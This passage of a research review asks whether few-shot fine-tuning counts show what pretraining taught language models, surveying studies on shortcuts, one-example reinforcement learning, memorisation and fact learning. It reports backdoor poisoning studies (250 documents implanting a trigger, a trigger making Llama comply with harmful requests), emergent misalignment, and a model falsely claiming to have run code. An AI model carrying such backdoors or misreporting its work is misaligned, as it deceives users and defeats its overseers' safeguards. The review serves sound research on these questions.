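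The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately installed. An automated search by other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each behaviour with 5% of the adapter's parameters. The model made false claims about code at 64% of the level it reached with unrestricted training, compared with 0% for each of the other two behaviours. This comparison is weaker than the one between matched models, because developers train chatbots not to recommend drugs, which could make that behaviour harder to learn even if the model has the concept.

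Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. Qwen3-8B presumably had the concept of flattery before any of this training, so both models in a matched pair had the concept, but only one had been trained to act on it. The method therefore detected availability, meaning how readily a model acts on a concept. It would probably miss a persona that a model had a good concept of but had never been trained to play.

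## Does the number of examples track what pretraining taught, when that is known?

Kane and colleagues compared models that differed only in their training after pretraining, so the comparison doesn't settle how much one can infer about pretraining from a small number of fine-tuning examples. To find out, researchers have to control what goes into pretraining, or at least measure what a model can do before they fine-tune it. Both are hard with a commercial language model, so most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks.

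### A grammatical rule against a shortcut

For *Learning Which Features Matter*, an early experiment of this kind, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained their own versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learns by filling in missing words. They used 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. For each amount, they trained 10 or 25 models and kept three of the same size that best predicted held-out text. They also included the public version, RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

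They then fine-tuned all 13 models to sort sentences into two classes, using training sentences that fitted two rules at once. In one task, a sentence belongs to class 1 if its main verb is in the "-ing" form. In the training data, the sentences in class 1 are also the only ones that contain the word "the":

- Class 1: "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase."
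- Class 0: "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase."

A model can sort these sentences perfectly either by finding the main verb or by looking for "the". To see which rule it had learned, Warstadt and colleagues tested it on new sentences where the two rules give opposite answers.

They also varied how much the training data favoured grammar. If "the vase" in the first sentence becomes "some vase", the sentence still belongs to class 1 but no longer contains "the", so it counts against the shortcut. They put 0, 10, 30 or 100 such disambiguating examples into a training set of 10,000. They did this for 20 pairings of a grammatical feature with a surface feature, and added nine control tasks in which only one feature predicted the class. Training with three learning rates for each made 267 runs per model and 3,471 in all.

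| Words of pretraining | Disambiguating examples at which grammar overtook the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached with 100 |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already divided between the two with none |

The ambiguous sentences don't favour either rule, so the number of disambiguating examples needed should depend on how much the model preferred the other rule to the grammatical one before fine-tuning. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these examples, as we would expect if example counts track what pretraining taught.

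The measurement is coarse, however. Increasing pretraining from 10 million words to 100 million made no difference detectable with the four settings. Warstadt and colleagues also chose the model size separately for each amount of text, so some of the effect may come from size. Every run made five passes over the data, so a model given ten disambiguating examples saw each one five times.

In the control tasks, where only the grammatical feature predicted the class, nearly all the models learned it almost perfectly and applied it to sentences built from new templates. However, models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. A model pretrained on 10 million words could pick out an "-ing" main verb when only that feature predicted the class, but it relied on the word "the" when either feature would work. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that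 models learn to represent grammatical features early in pretraining and learn to prefer them much later.

The number of examples needed also depended on which shortcut competed with the grammatical rule. When the shortcut was sentence length, most models followed the grammatical rule with no disambiguating examples. When it was title case, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 such examples to learn a rule about irregular past verbs, and RoBERTa-base needed 10. So even when we know exactly how much pretraining a model had, the count measures a concept only relative to a particular shortcut.

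### Predicting the count from ease of extraction

If models represent a feature long before they prefer it, we need some other way to predict which features they will use. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-trained Models* (Lovering et al., 2021) proposed measuring how "extractable" a feature is by training a classifier to detect it from the pretrained model's representations, then counting the bits needed to transmit the labels together with the classifier. Fewer bits mean that the classifier learned the feature faster. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona et al., 2023), Lovering and colleagues found that fine-tuned models relied more on features that were easier to extract, even when those features predicted the labels less well. A feature's influence depended on its extractability and on the evidence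 for or against it in the fine-tuning data.

Cruz and colleagues tested whether the same holds for reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text if the prompt had a target feature and negative text if it didn't. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the target feature was a rating above six. The shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. Most training prompts had both features or neither, and a chosen share had only the shortcut, which provided evidence against relying on it.

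When no training prompts contradicted the shortcut, the models scored higher on prompts where the two features disagreed if the target was easy to extract compared with the shortcut. The easiest targets needed no counterexamples. As extraction got harder, the required share of counterexamples in the training prompts rose to 1% for a task about the words "film" and "movie", 5% for the rating task and 50% for a task about counting spaces.

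The 50% figure is a doubtful measure of learning. In the space-counting task, the model's score on prompts with both features fell sharply when the share of counterexamples was high. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt, which is correct when only the shortcut is present. On most tasks, the models also performed inconsistently on prompts that had the target without the shortcut, a combination that never appeared in training. The order of the tasks supports the idea that ease of extraction governs how much evidence a model needs, but high scores don't show that the models had learned every target.

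The predictor and the outcome also overlap somewhat, because both measure learning speed. Extractability measures how quickly a classifier learns a feature from clean data, and the example count measures how quickly the model learns to use it from ambiguous data. It isn't very surprising that one predicts the other, but the prediction is useful because researchers can measure extractability before fine-tuning.

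*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) explains why measuring how easily information can be extracted from a representation is better than testing only whether it is present. Researchers often train a classifier, or probe, to predict a property from a model's representations, and take high accuracy as a sign that the model has learned the property. But in some studies, probes did just as well on random representations, which pretraining had not shaped. Immer and colleagues instead score a representation by the probability that the best-suited probe, using that representation, assigns to the full set of labels, averaged over the probe's possible settings. A probe flexible enough to fit anything spreads its probability over many sets of labels, so it scores poorly on the real one.

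Across 28 tasks, random representations never beat pretrained ones by this measure. But on some tasks about word forms, fastText, an older system that gives each word a single fixed representation, beat BERT, whose richer representations take account of the surrounding sentence. BERT may well contain the same information in a form that is harder for a probe to use.

### When equal knowledge gives unequal counts

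Two models can also learn the same things in pretraining but need different numbers of examples for fine-tuning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives this from an exact calculation for diagonal linear networks. Such a network multiplies each input number by a coefficient and adds the results. Each coefficient is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight, so changing either weight can make it grow.

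In this theory, a feature is one of the network's inputs. The pretraining task depends on a tenth of the inputs, and the fine-tuning task depends either on the same ones (shared features) or on different ones (new features). The second layer is reset before fine-tuning, so the network retains what it learned in pretraining only in the sizes of its first-layer weights.

When there are fewer fine-tuning examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the examples exactly. Anguita and colleagues prove that training ends at the set with the lowest total penalty, where a coefficient z contributes

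penalty(z) = (s ÷ 4) × (1 − √(1 + u²) + u × arcsinh(u)), with u = 2z ÷ s

In the simplest case, where the two layers start out equally large and the reset sets the second layer to zero,

s = 2c × (1 + √(1 + (b ÷ c)²))

Here b is the coefficient the network learned for that input in pretraining, and c is the overall scale of its weights before pretraining. A larger b makes s larger and the penalty smaller, so fine-tuning tends to fit new examples with features the network has used before.

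The preference for shared features weakens as c grows. Suppose that b is 3.2 for a shared feature and 0 for a new one, and that the fine-tuning task needs a coefficient of 3.2, which is typical of the paper's tasks. If c is 0.001, the penalty is 0.74 for the shared feature and 11.2 for the new one, a ratio of about 15. If c is 1, the ratio is about 2. If c is 10, the two penalties differ by only 2% and pretraining gives almost no advantage, even though the network learned its pretraining task perfectly in all three cases.

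The relative size of the two layers also matters. If the second layer starts out larger than the first, the pretrained features get smaller first-layer weights. The network then relies on them less and becomes better at finding a solution that uses only a few features. This hurts when the fine-tuning task uses all the pretrained features and helps when it uses only a tenth of them. Anguita and colleagues prove that a network's reliance on pretrained features and its preference for few features can't both be as strong as possible.

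They distinguish four regimes according to this trade-off. At the extremes, a network either reuses its pretrained features with little change or makes no use of them, in which case it picks out a few features afresh or spreads its solution over many. The fourth regime lies between these extremes and combines some reuse with some refinement. A researcher who saw slow learning in a network that made no use of its pretrained features might wrongly conclude that pretraining had taught it nothing relevant.

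Real language models are much more complicated, and developers don't usually reset part of a model before fine-tuning it. Anguita and colleagues did check some of their predictions on an image classifier that they pretrained on 98 kinds of object and fine-tuned to tell apart two more. They repeated this for 50 random choices of classes. Making the earlier layers' initial weights smaller improved the classifier's accuracy on new images after fine-tuning, and making all the initial weights larger reduced it. These results support the role of scale but not the predictions about shared and new features, because the experiment didn't control which features the old and new classes shared.

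### The order and mixture of pretraining data

The order of pretraining data can have a similar effect. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. Four solved examples in the prompt showed which one to copy. In the balanced curriculum, the two tasks were equally common throughout. In the imbalanced one, 90% of the data at the start involved copying the last symbol, and this share fell steadily to 50%.

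All 100 models trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned both tasks well enough to solve new strings, but only 22 of the 100 balanced models did. Bruijns and colleagues kept only the models that scored at least 90% on both tasks, then fine-tuned them to refuse one task and continue doing the other. The imbalanced models rarely refused the task they were supposed to keep doing, but the balanced models refused much of it, particularly early in fine-tuning, when they had seen few examples.

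Their explanation is that balanced training puts both tasks through the same part of the network. Disabling the second layer's attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, reduced accuracy on both tasks in the balanced models. In the imbalanced models, it cut accuracy at copying the first symbol to 2% but left the other task at 99%. Fine-tuning built refusal on whichever components already did the copying, so refusal spread between tasks when they shared those components.

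Emergent misalignment involves the same kind of spreading. If the explanation holds for large models, a few examples might change a model broadly because pretraining happened to route several behaviours through one pathway, even if the model has no single concept, such as malice, that covers them all.

In the copying task, the imbalanced models also saw more last-symbol examples overall. A second experiment mostly removes this difference. Bruijns and colleagues trained models on short artificial biographies with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". Overall, about 40% of the sentences in each curriculum broke a rule, but that share stayed constant in one curriculum and rose from 5% to 80% in the other. They then fine-tuned all the models on sentences that followed the rules.

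Afterwards, both groups of models almost never broke a rule when writing freely. But when a prompt named Bob and asked for his job, the models with the constant share gave more probability to wrong answers. The pretraining data and the fine-tuning were nearly the same for both groups, so the difference must come from the order of the pretraining data. The difference would be easy to miss because it showed up only on the targeted prompts.

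*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reproduces emergent misalignment in artificial worlds, where the experimenters know all of the pretraining data. A prompt in these worlds is a sequence of "steps", each written as one of several short strings of tokens. A domain determines which steps can occur and in what order, much as medicine or finance determines which ideas come up in a conversation. A task determines which steps the answer should contain. Each task has two acceptable kinds of answer. One might give the last step in the sequence, for example, and the other the first.

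The paper calls one variant aligned and the other misaligned, though neither is better in itself. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 was pretrained on both, fine-tuned to give the aligned variant everywhere, and then fine-tuned on the misaligned variant for one task in one domain. The misaligned variant spread to other domains and tasks, and more to similar ones, with task similarity mattering more than domain similarity. These worlds contain no malicious characters, so broad misbehaviour after narrow training doesn't by itself show that a model has selected a malicious character.

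Across six tasks, the better the model had learned a task before the misaligned fine-tuning, the more the misalignment spread to other domains. This could have been because hard tasks are also harder to misalign, but a weaker relation remained after dividing the spread by the amount of misalignment in the training domain.

The other result comes from changing the pretraining mixture. On the hardest task, raising the misaligned variant's share of the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled its later spread to other domains, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18% whatever the mixture. A third of the data may already have been enough for the model to learn both variants of an easy task thoroughly, so that further exposure added little.

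Since the fine-tuning was the same for every mixture, these figures measure how far a behaviour spreads after a fixed amount of training, not how many examples it needs to spread that far. The two are probably related, because a behaviour that spreads further from the same examples should reach a chosen level with fewer of them. But nobody has yet measured the number of examples needed in these worlds.

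### Two million attempts at one problem

The lowest example count in this literature is one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the OpenAI researchers who studied the toxic persona) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one also gave 73.6%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a small model with extra pretraining on mathematics.

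The model trained extensively on its one example. At each step, it wrote 1,024 attempts at the same problem, and a program checked the final answers. The best results came after as many as 2,000 steps, or about two million attempts. The model solved the training problem almost every time before step 100, but its average over six mathematics tests rose by another 9.9 percentage points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to a term in the training objective that rewards varied output. The term keeps the model trying new approaches, and the model can still learn from its occasional failures.

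Still, very little information came from outside the model. Another successful example asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, and its answer is 12.8. The problem and answer together are a few dozen words, too few to contain a course in competition mathematics. The model wrote all the attempts itself and the program only compared their answers with 12.8, so anyone who had the starting model, the problem and its answer could run the whole training again.

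The answer is slightly wrong. The exact value is closer to 12.7, which the model already gave in 57.8% of its attempts before this training. Choosing this problem required an earlier training run on all 1,209 problems. But the choice made little difference, since most of the others tested, including some that the selection method ranked low, raised the score by about 30 points.

Much of the gain came from answer format. Before fine-tuning, the model put its final answer in the required box only about 60% of the time, and on roughly 40% of the MATH500 problems it ended by repeating itself. When Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the program could read, right or wrong, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 65.4%. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem raised it to 72.8%. The format reward therefore produced 80% of the gain on MATH500. Averaged over the six tests, it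 produced two-thirds of the gain.

Other tests gave similar results. Twenty training steps with only the term that encourages variety, and no reward for answers, brought the model to 63.4%. Training towards 929725, an answer it never produced, gave 64.4%. Training towards 4, a wrong answer it sometimes produced, gave 57.0%, still far above where it started. The right answer to the one problem therefore added perhaps 10 points, and the rest of the gain came from getting the model to use what it had already learned.

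The remaining gain seems to come from reaching the right answer more often, not just presenting it better. When a second model graded the answers without regard to the box, the score rose by almost the same amount, from 35.8% to 74.6%. A larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the model improved from 51.0% to 75.4% without training when its prompt included the sail problem and a solution it had written itself. Training it on the same problem gave 79.2%.

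Some of their further results allow a rough test of whether counts track pretraining. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a general model of the same size without the extra mathematics pretraining. Its average over the six tests rose from 2.0% before training to 15.0% after training on one problem, 16.5% on four, 21.0% on sixteen and 22.0% on all 1,209. It therefore needed sixteen problems to get 95% of its full improvement, whereas the mathematics model got 95% of its own improvement from one.

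This is about as direct a match between pretraining and example count as anyone has reported, but it comes from only two models. The general model scored only 3.2% on MATH500 at first, so it probably had more to learn about format too. When Morris and colleagues limited the number of trained parameters instead of the number of examples, a general model did better than a mathematical one. But their models were larger, and the general one had already been trained to follow instructions.

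### Where one example fails

If training on one problem works because the model already has the ability, it should fail when the model lacks that ability. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?* by repeating the one-example experiment on other models and tasks. They first measured each model's ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16, so pass@k detects abilities that a single attempt usually misses.

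Wu and colleagues trained each model for 300 steps on one selected example and compared the result with training on a full dataset. SynLogic is a collection of 35 kinds of logic puzzle. Operation, Counterfactual and Logic are parts of KOR-Bench, a benchmark of reasoning tasks designed to depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. The last column is their classification, based on pass@k.

| Model | Test | Before | One example | Full dataset | Ability beforehand |
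|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 | Strong |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 | Strong |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Counterfactual | 17.2 | 38.4 | 79.6 | Strong |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Logic | 8.0 | 8.0 | 46.4 | Weak |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 | Weak |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 | Strong |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 | Weak |
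| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 | Weak |

The SynLogic rows are the most informative. Both models improved a great deal when trained on the full dataset, so they could learn these puzzles, but training on one example did not improve them. On MATH500, by contrast, one example gave Qwen2.5-7B 81% of the improvement from the full dataset.

Memorized test questions can't explain the whole pattern. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 40.2% of the time, so it had probably seen many of them in pretraining. It never did this for Operation questions, yet training on one example still raised its score on them. Rewarding wrong answers also raised its Operation score, from 27.2 to 60.8. The model can't have learned the operations from wrong answers, so it must already have been able to do many of them.

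The SynLogic failure could also have happened because the model never solved the selected puzzle at the start. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares a model's attempts with one another, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Wu and colleagues therefore tried two other puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B initially solved one in five of 16 attempts and the other in one of 16. It soon learned both and got better at other puzzles of the same kind, but not at other kinds.

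This makes the contrast with mathematics less clear. One example also worked for SynLogic, but only within one of its 35 kinds of puzzle, whereas a single mathematics problem helped across algebra, geometry and probability. The reason may be that mathematics problems have more in common. Most of the gain in mathematics seems to come from finishing an answer and presenting it properly, which helps with every mathematics problem, while solving one kind of logic puzzle may have little to do with solving another.

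The Llama results in mathematics are also weaker evidence than they look. Even the full dataset raised the score by only 6.1 points, so there was little improvement for a single example to reproduce. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and it scored 45.8% on MATH500 after training on one problem, compared with 43.2% after training on all 1,209. Prior ability predicts fairly well whether one example will help, but there is no sharp cutoff.

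Pass@k is also a measure of ease, since a high value means that a model can already produce the right answer sometimes and training only has to make it more frequent. It doesn't show where the ability came from, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through post-training before the test. A model with a low pass@k may still have relevant knowledge. Warstadt's smaller models could recognise the grammatical features but still followed the shortcut until they had seen dozens of counterexamples.

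When researchers know or can measure what a model learned in pretraining, the number of fine-tuning examples it needs tracks that knowledge only roughly. The number depends on how easily the model can use a concept compared with whatever else would explain the same examples. A high number is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

These experiments are much less informative about whether a low count shows that a concept is present, because they hardly ever tested a concept that was absent. Warstadt and colleagues excluded runs in which the model had failed the control task for a feature. In the artificial worlds, the misaligned variant made up at least 32.5% of pretraining in the reported comparisons. Both designs compare concepts that are easier and harder to use, and neither measures how many examples a model would need for a concept absent from its pretraining.

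## Can a few examples install something that pretraining did not supply?

Researchers can test this by teaching a model something they made up, such as a meaningless phrase that should trigger a behaviour, a string of random bits, or a fact about a metal that doesn't exist. Pretraining can't have supplied any of these, yet models can learn them from little data.

### A new link between a phrase and a behaviour

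A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents it takes to create one during pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked a trigger phrase to writing gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to form the link, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, which reduced the share of poisoned text from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the effect was no weaker.

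Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success depended mainly on how many examples contained the trigger, and increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Bayes' rule would predict this, since text without the trigger carries almost no evidence about what should follow the trigger.

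Whether 250 documents is a small number depends on the comparison. They contain about 420,000 tokens, more than half as many as the LIMA fine-tuning set. That is a tiny fraction of the 260 billion tokens the largest models trained on, but far more than it takes to state the rule, which fits in one sentence.

A defender of the inference from few examples can reply that the models could already produce the output and only had to learn to link it to the trigger. This is plausible for another backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, which switched a model from English to German. A few hundred documents could hardly teach a model German, so it must have learned the language from the rest of its data. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours like these, and left open whether more complex ones would need more documents.

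### Whether the reply explains too much

A language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, so any output was "already possible" before fine-tuning. If that were enough to defend the inference from sample efficiency to latent concepts, no experiment could count against it.

A definition from Vergara-Browne and colleagues makes the reply more precise. They define the information a model contains about a task as the number of bits by which access to the model shortens the shortest program for that task. A program that writes fluent German would be very long without a language model and can be short with one, so the reply works for the German backdoor, where the model supplied nearly everything. The reply fails for the gibberish backdoor because a program that writes random tokens takes only a few lines even without a model, which left the model little to supply.

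Put this way, the inference is almost true by definition. Suppose a certain number of bits of training data are enough to make a model do a task. The data and a short training script form a program that does the task with the model's help. If every program that does the task without the model is much longer, the model must have supplied the difference.

No counterexample could refute this version, but it establishes only that the model contained information that helped, which might be general knowledge of English and arithmetic rather than a ready-made concept. The claim that a model already had a particular persona is stronger and could be false, so it needs evidence that the persona is what helped.

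### Memorising after one exposure

In 2023, many people fine-tuning language models noticed that the training loss stayed fairly level during each pass through the data, then dropped suddenly when the next pass began. *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023) reports this pattern in a model trained on multiple-choice science questions. The loss fell from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first pass and to under 0.2 after the second. Howard and Whitaker first suspected a bug, but concluded that the model was memorising questions it had seen only once.

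In one experiment, the model's loss on new questions got worse during the second pass because its predictions had become overconfident but no more accurate. Howard and Whitaker suggested that pretrained models learn so fast because fine-tuning can draw on their existing knowledge. They couldn't test this with their data, since a model that memorises science questions may be using science learned in pretraining.

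Random data removes that possibility. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each. Each bit was effectively a coin flip, so a network could predict a string only by storing it. They counted a string as memorised once the network predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

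The networks got better at memorising as training went on. Some strings appeared much more often than others, and the rarer ones, which the networks tended to learn later, needed fewer presentations. In 12-layer networks, a string that appeared a tenth as often needed only about a fifth as many presentations. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings after 40,000 training steps, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation.

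These networks had trained only on random bits, so they had no concept that could have made the new strings easier to learn. Instead, they had acquired a better way of storing strings. In the one-layer networks, the attention component learned to pass on information that identified the string, and the feed-forward component, which processes each position separately, stored what came next. When Nguyen and colleagues restored the feed-forward component from before the switch, the network could again recall some of the old strings.

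One-exposure memorisation therefore shows that learning something from one example doesn't imply a latent concept. It doesn't refute the fuller argument, which also requires the behaviour to be too complex for the examples to specify. Memorising a random 100-bit string doesn't meet that requirement, because one example containing the string specifies it fully.

Larger networks also memorised faster. The rate of memorisation grew in much the same way at every size, but it kept growing for longer in larger networks. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models, which overfitting and training settings don't fully explain. If a larger model needs fewer examples to adopt a persona, that may be because it learns everything faster, including things that make no sense.

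### How many exposures a fact needs

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that the chance of recalling a fact rises roughly with the logarithm of its frequency in the pretraining data, so each doubling of its frequency adds about the same amount. This means there is no single number of exposures at which a model learns a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) recommends reporting recall as a curve over the number of encounters, partly because "learned" has no clear cutoff.

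The number of presentations needed to learn a fact also depends on what the model already knows. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their catalogue numbers, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. They counted a term as latent knowledge if the model gave the right catalogue number at least once in 50 random attempts before training. The model learned those terms after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, compared with 11.4 for the rest. Each pass contained five wordings of every fact, so these averages correspond to about 15 and 57 presentations.

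The terms without latent knowledge took longer to learn, but the model still learned 69.7% of them within 20 passes, compared with 98.4% of the others. The average of 11.4 passes probably understates the difference, since nearly a third of these terms were still unlearned when training stopped. Still, 57 presentations is not many, and a researcher who had only that figure might have read it as a sign of latent knowledge.

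Learning these pairs did little to help the model with terms outside the training set. In a parallel experiment with a catalogue of gene functions, a model trained on 400 terms gave the right number for only 5.8% of the 379 held-out terms it had previously got wrong. The model could store the pairs, but it isn't surprising that it rarely generalized from them, because a term's catalogue number hardly follows from its meaning.

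### Storing a fact and using it

A fact should have consequences, so we can test whether a model has learned more than the sentence stating it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they compared training on one sentence, repeated in two formats, with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

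They then asked questions that had not appeared in training, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict marking, the model had to say that the vessel would melt, while under lenient marking it only had to state the relevant fact. After training on the repeated sentence, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models often stated the fact without using it correctly. After training on the varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

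When O'Neill and colleagues extended training on the repeated sentence from 24 steps to 192, recall stayed high, but the models did not consistently get better at applying the fact. Training on 24 examples that only restated the fact or asked for it cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, so the benefit of variety didn't come only from showing the model the fact's consequences. Larger models may memorise faster, but after training on one sentence, the gap was about as large with 8 billion parameters as with 4 billion.

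Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, found a similar split with documents about invented events. Models improved least at answering questions about the events when trained on structured lists of facts, and more when trained on news stories, blog posts and other varied documents. When invented documents made up half or all of the training data, the models appeared to memorise the wording without generalising at any point. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also warn that some of the improvement may come from learning what the invented documents are generally like, rather than the individual facts.

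New information can also spread to contexts where it doesn't apply. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on unusual short texts, one at a time. After a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model became more likely to call sand, polluted water and human skin vermilion. The less probable a text's keyword (here, "vermilion") had been in that text before training, the more it spread, and this relation was already clear after three presentations of the text. Rewriting texts to make the keyword less surprising reduced the spread by a median of 50% to 75%, depending on the model.

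A model that calls everything vermilion after very little training has changed broadly, but it is implausible that the training selected a latent concept of a vermilion world. The effect was much weaker across unrelated themes, such as from colours to jobs, so it poorly explains why a model would become malicious on every subject. It could still inflate a persona measurement if the test questions tend to elicit words from the training examples.

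*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) suggests that rules that apply to new cases are harder to install than single facts. The researchers tuned a language model to learn logical rules from examples. The model also improved on rules it had not trained on, provided they used the same logical components, but it stayed near chance on some rules that people do learn. The researchers think the tuning mostly gave more weight to concepts the model already had, since the model had done well on the task before tuning, but they don't rule out that it taught new ones.

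### A matched control

Learning from a few examples is little evidence that a model already had a concept until we know how many examples the same model would need to learn something it has no concept of. We can find out by also training it on an arbitrary rule, keeping everything else the same.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model to sort words into groups A and B. The words come from 16 equally common categories: eight kinds of animals, such as birds and fish, and eight kinds of objects, such as tools and musical instruments. The researcher could use a natural rule, which puts every animal in group A. Or they could use an arbitrary rule, which fills group A with four animal categories and four object categories picked at random. To someone with no concept of an animal, both rules are lists of eight categories. Both rules also apply to words outside the training set.

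Both runs start from the same model and use the same words in the same order, with answers of the same format and length and equal numbers of A and B. They also use the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and train the same parameters. The researcher repeats the comparison at many dataset sizes, with several random seeds and several arbitrary rules, since any one arbitrary rule might happen to match a pattern the model learned in pretraining. For each rule, the researcher records how many examples it takes for the model to reach 90% accuracy on new words.

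Suppose the natural rule takes 20 examples and the arbitrary one takes 25. The 20 then tells us almost nothing about whether the model groups animals together. A learner that remembers a category's label after one example, and guesses on categories it hasn't met, has an expected accuracy after n random examples of

1 − ½ × (15/16)ⁿ

This reaches 90% after 25 examples for either rule. A model that learns categories quickly could therefore need close to the same number of examples as the natural rule required, even without a concept of an animal.

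Now suppose the arbitrary rule takes 2,000 examples, or about 125 per category. The model learned the natural rule from a hundredth as many, so it must have used something the animal categories share that it could already detect. The natural rule took 20 examples in both cases, so we need the control to distinguish them.

Even the second result wouldn't prove that the model uses the concept "animal" rather than a closely related one, such as "has eyes". The control also doesn't measure everything pretraining supplied. For example, the model needs pretraining to know that a trout is a fish, but the comparison doesn't measure this knowledge because it helps equally with both rules.

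Shuffling the labels at random is easier, but it doesn't test whether the model had the concept before fine-tuning. In *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025), a model fine-tuned on three kinds of relation between concepts stayed near the chance level of one third when the labels were shuffled. This shows that the real labels contained a pattern. But shuffled labels contain no rule that could apply to new cases, so a model would do better with the real labels even if their rule was new to it.

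*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes a stricter shuffled control for a model that learns from another model's choices. The control assigns the same answers to different questions, so that it agrees with the original choices only half the time. It also matches how often the answers go against the starting model's own preference at each level of difficulty. An arbitrary rule should meet this second condition too. Otherwise, the model might need more examples to learn the rule only because its individual answers were more surprising.

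The effect of a few examples can also depend on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained models on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an American bird name that appears in an 1838 book but is no longer in use. At most 10% of the models' later answers to Michael sounded like someone from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, raised the rate to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it, while the rate for other users stayed low. With only 100 of the old names in the same total amount of data, Gemma's rate was 7.7%.

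So whether 600 examples are enough depends on the rest of the training data. Clarke and colleagues suggest that without the contrasting examples, the model links the old-fashioned answers to the task of naming birds, and that with them it links the answers to Michael. Souly and colleagues may have seen little effect from adding more ordinary data because their fine-tuning sets always included contrasting examples, in which the model was to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

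### Comparisons that come close

Rytting and Wingate (2021) made an early comparison of this kind in *Leveraging the Inductive Bias of Large Language Models for Abstract Textual Reasoning*. They fine-tuned T5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to track objects as someone moved them between containers. For the control, they replaced every English word in the sentence templates with an invented one, so that "contains" became "sixnqkxb", and left the object names in English. The two versions had the same structure, but the gibberish one was harder for T5 to learn.

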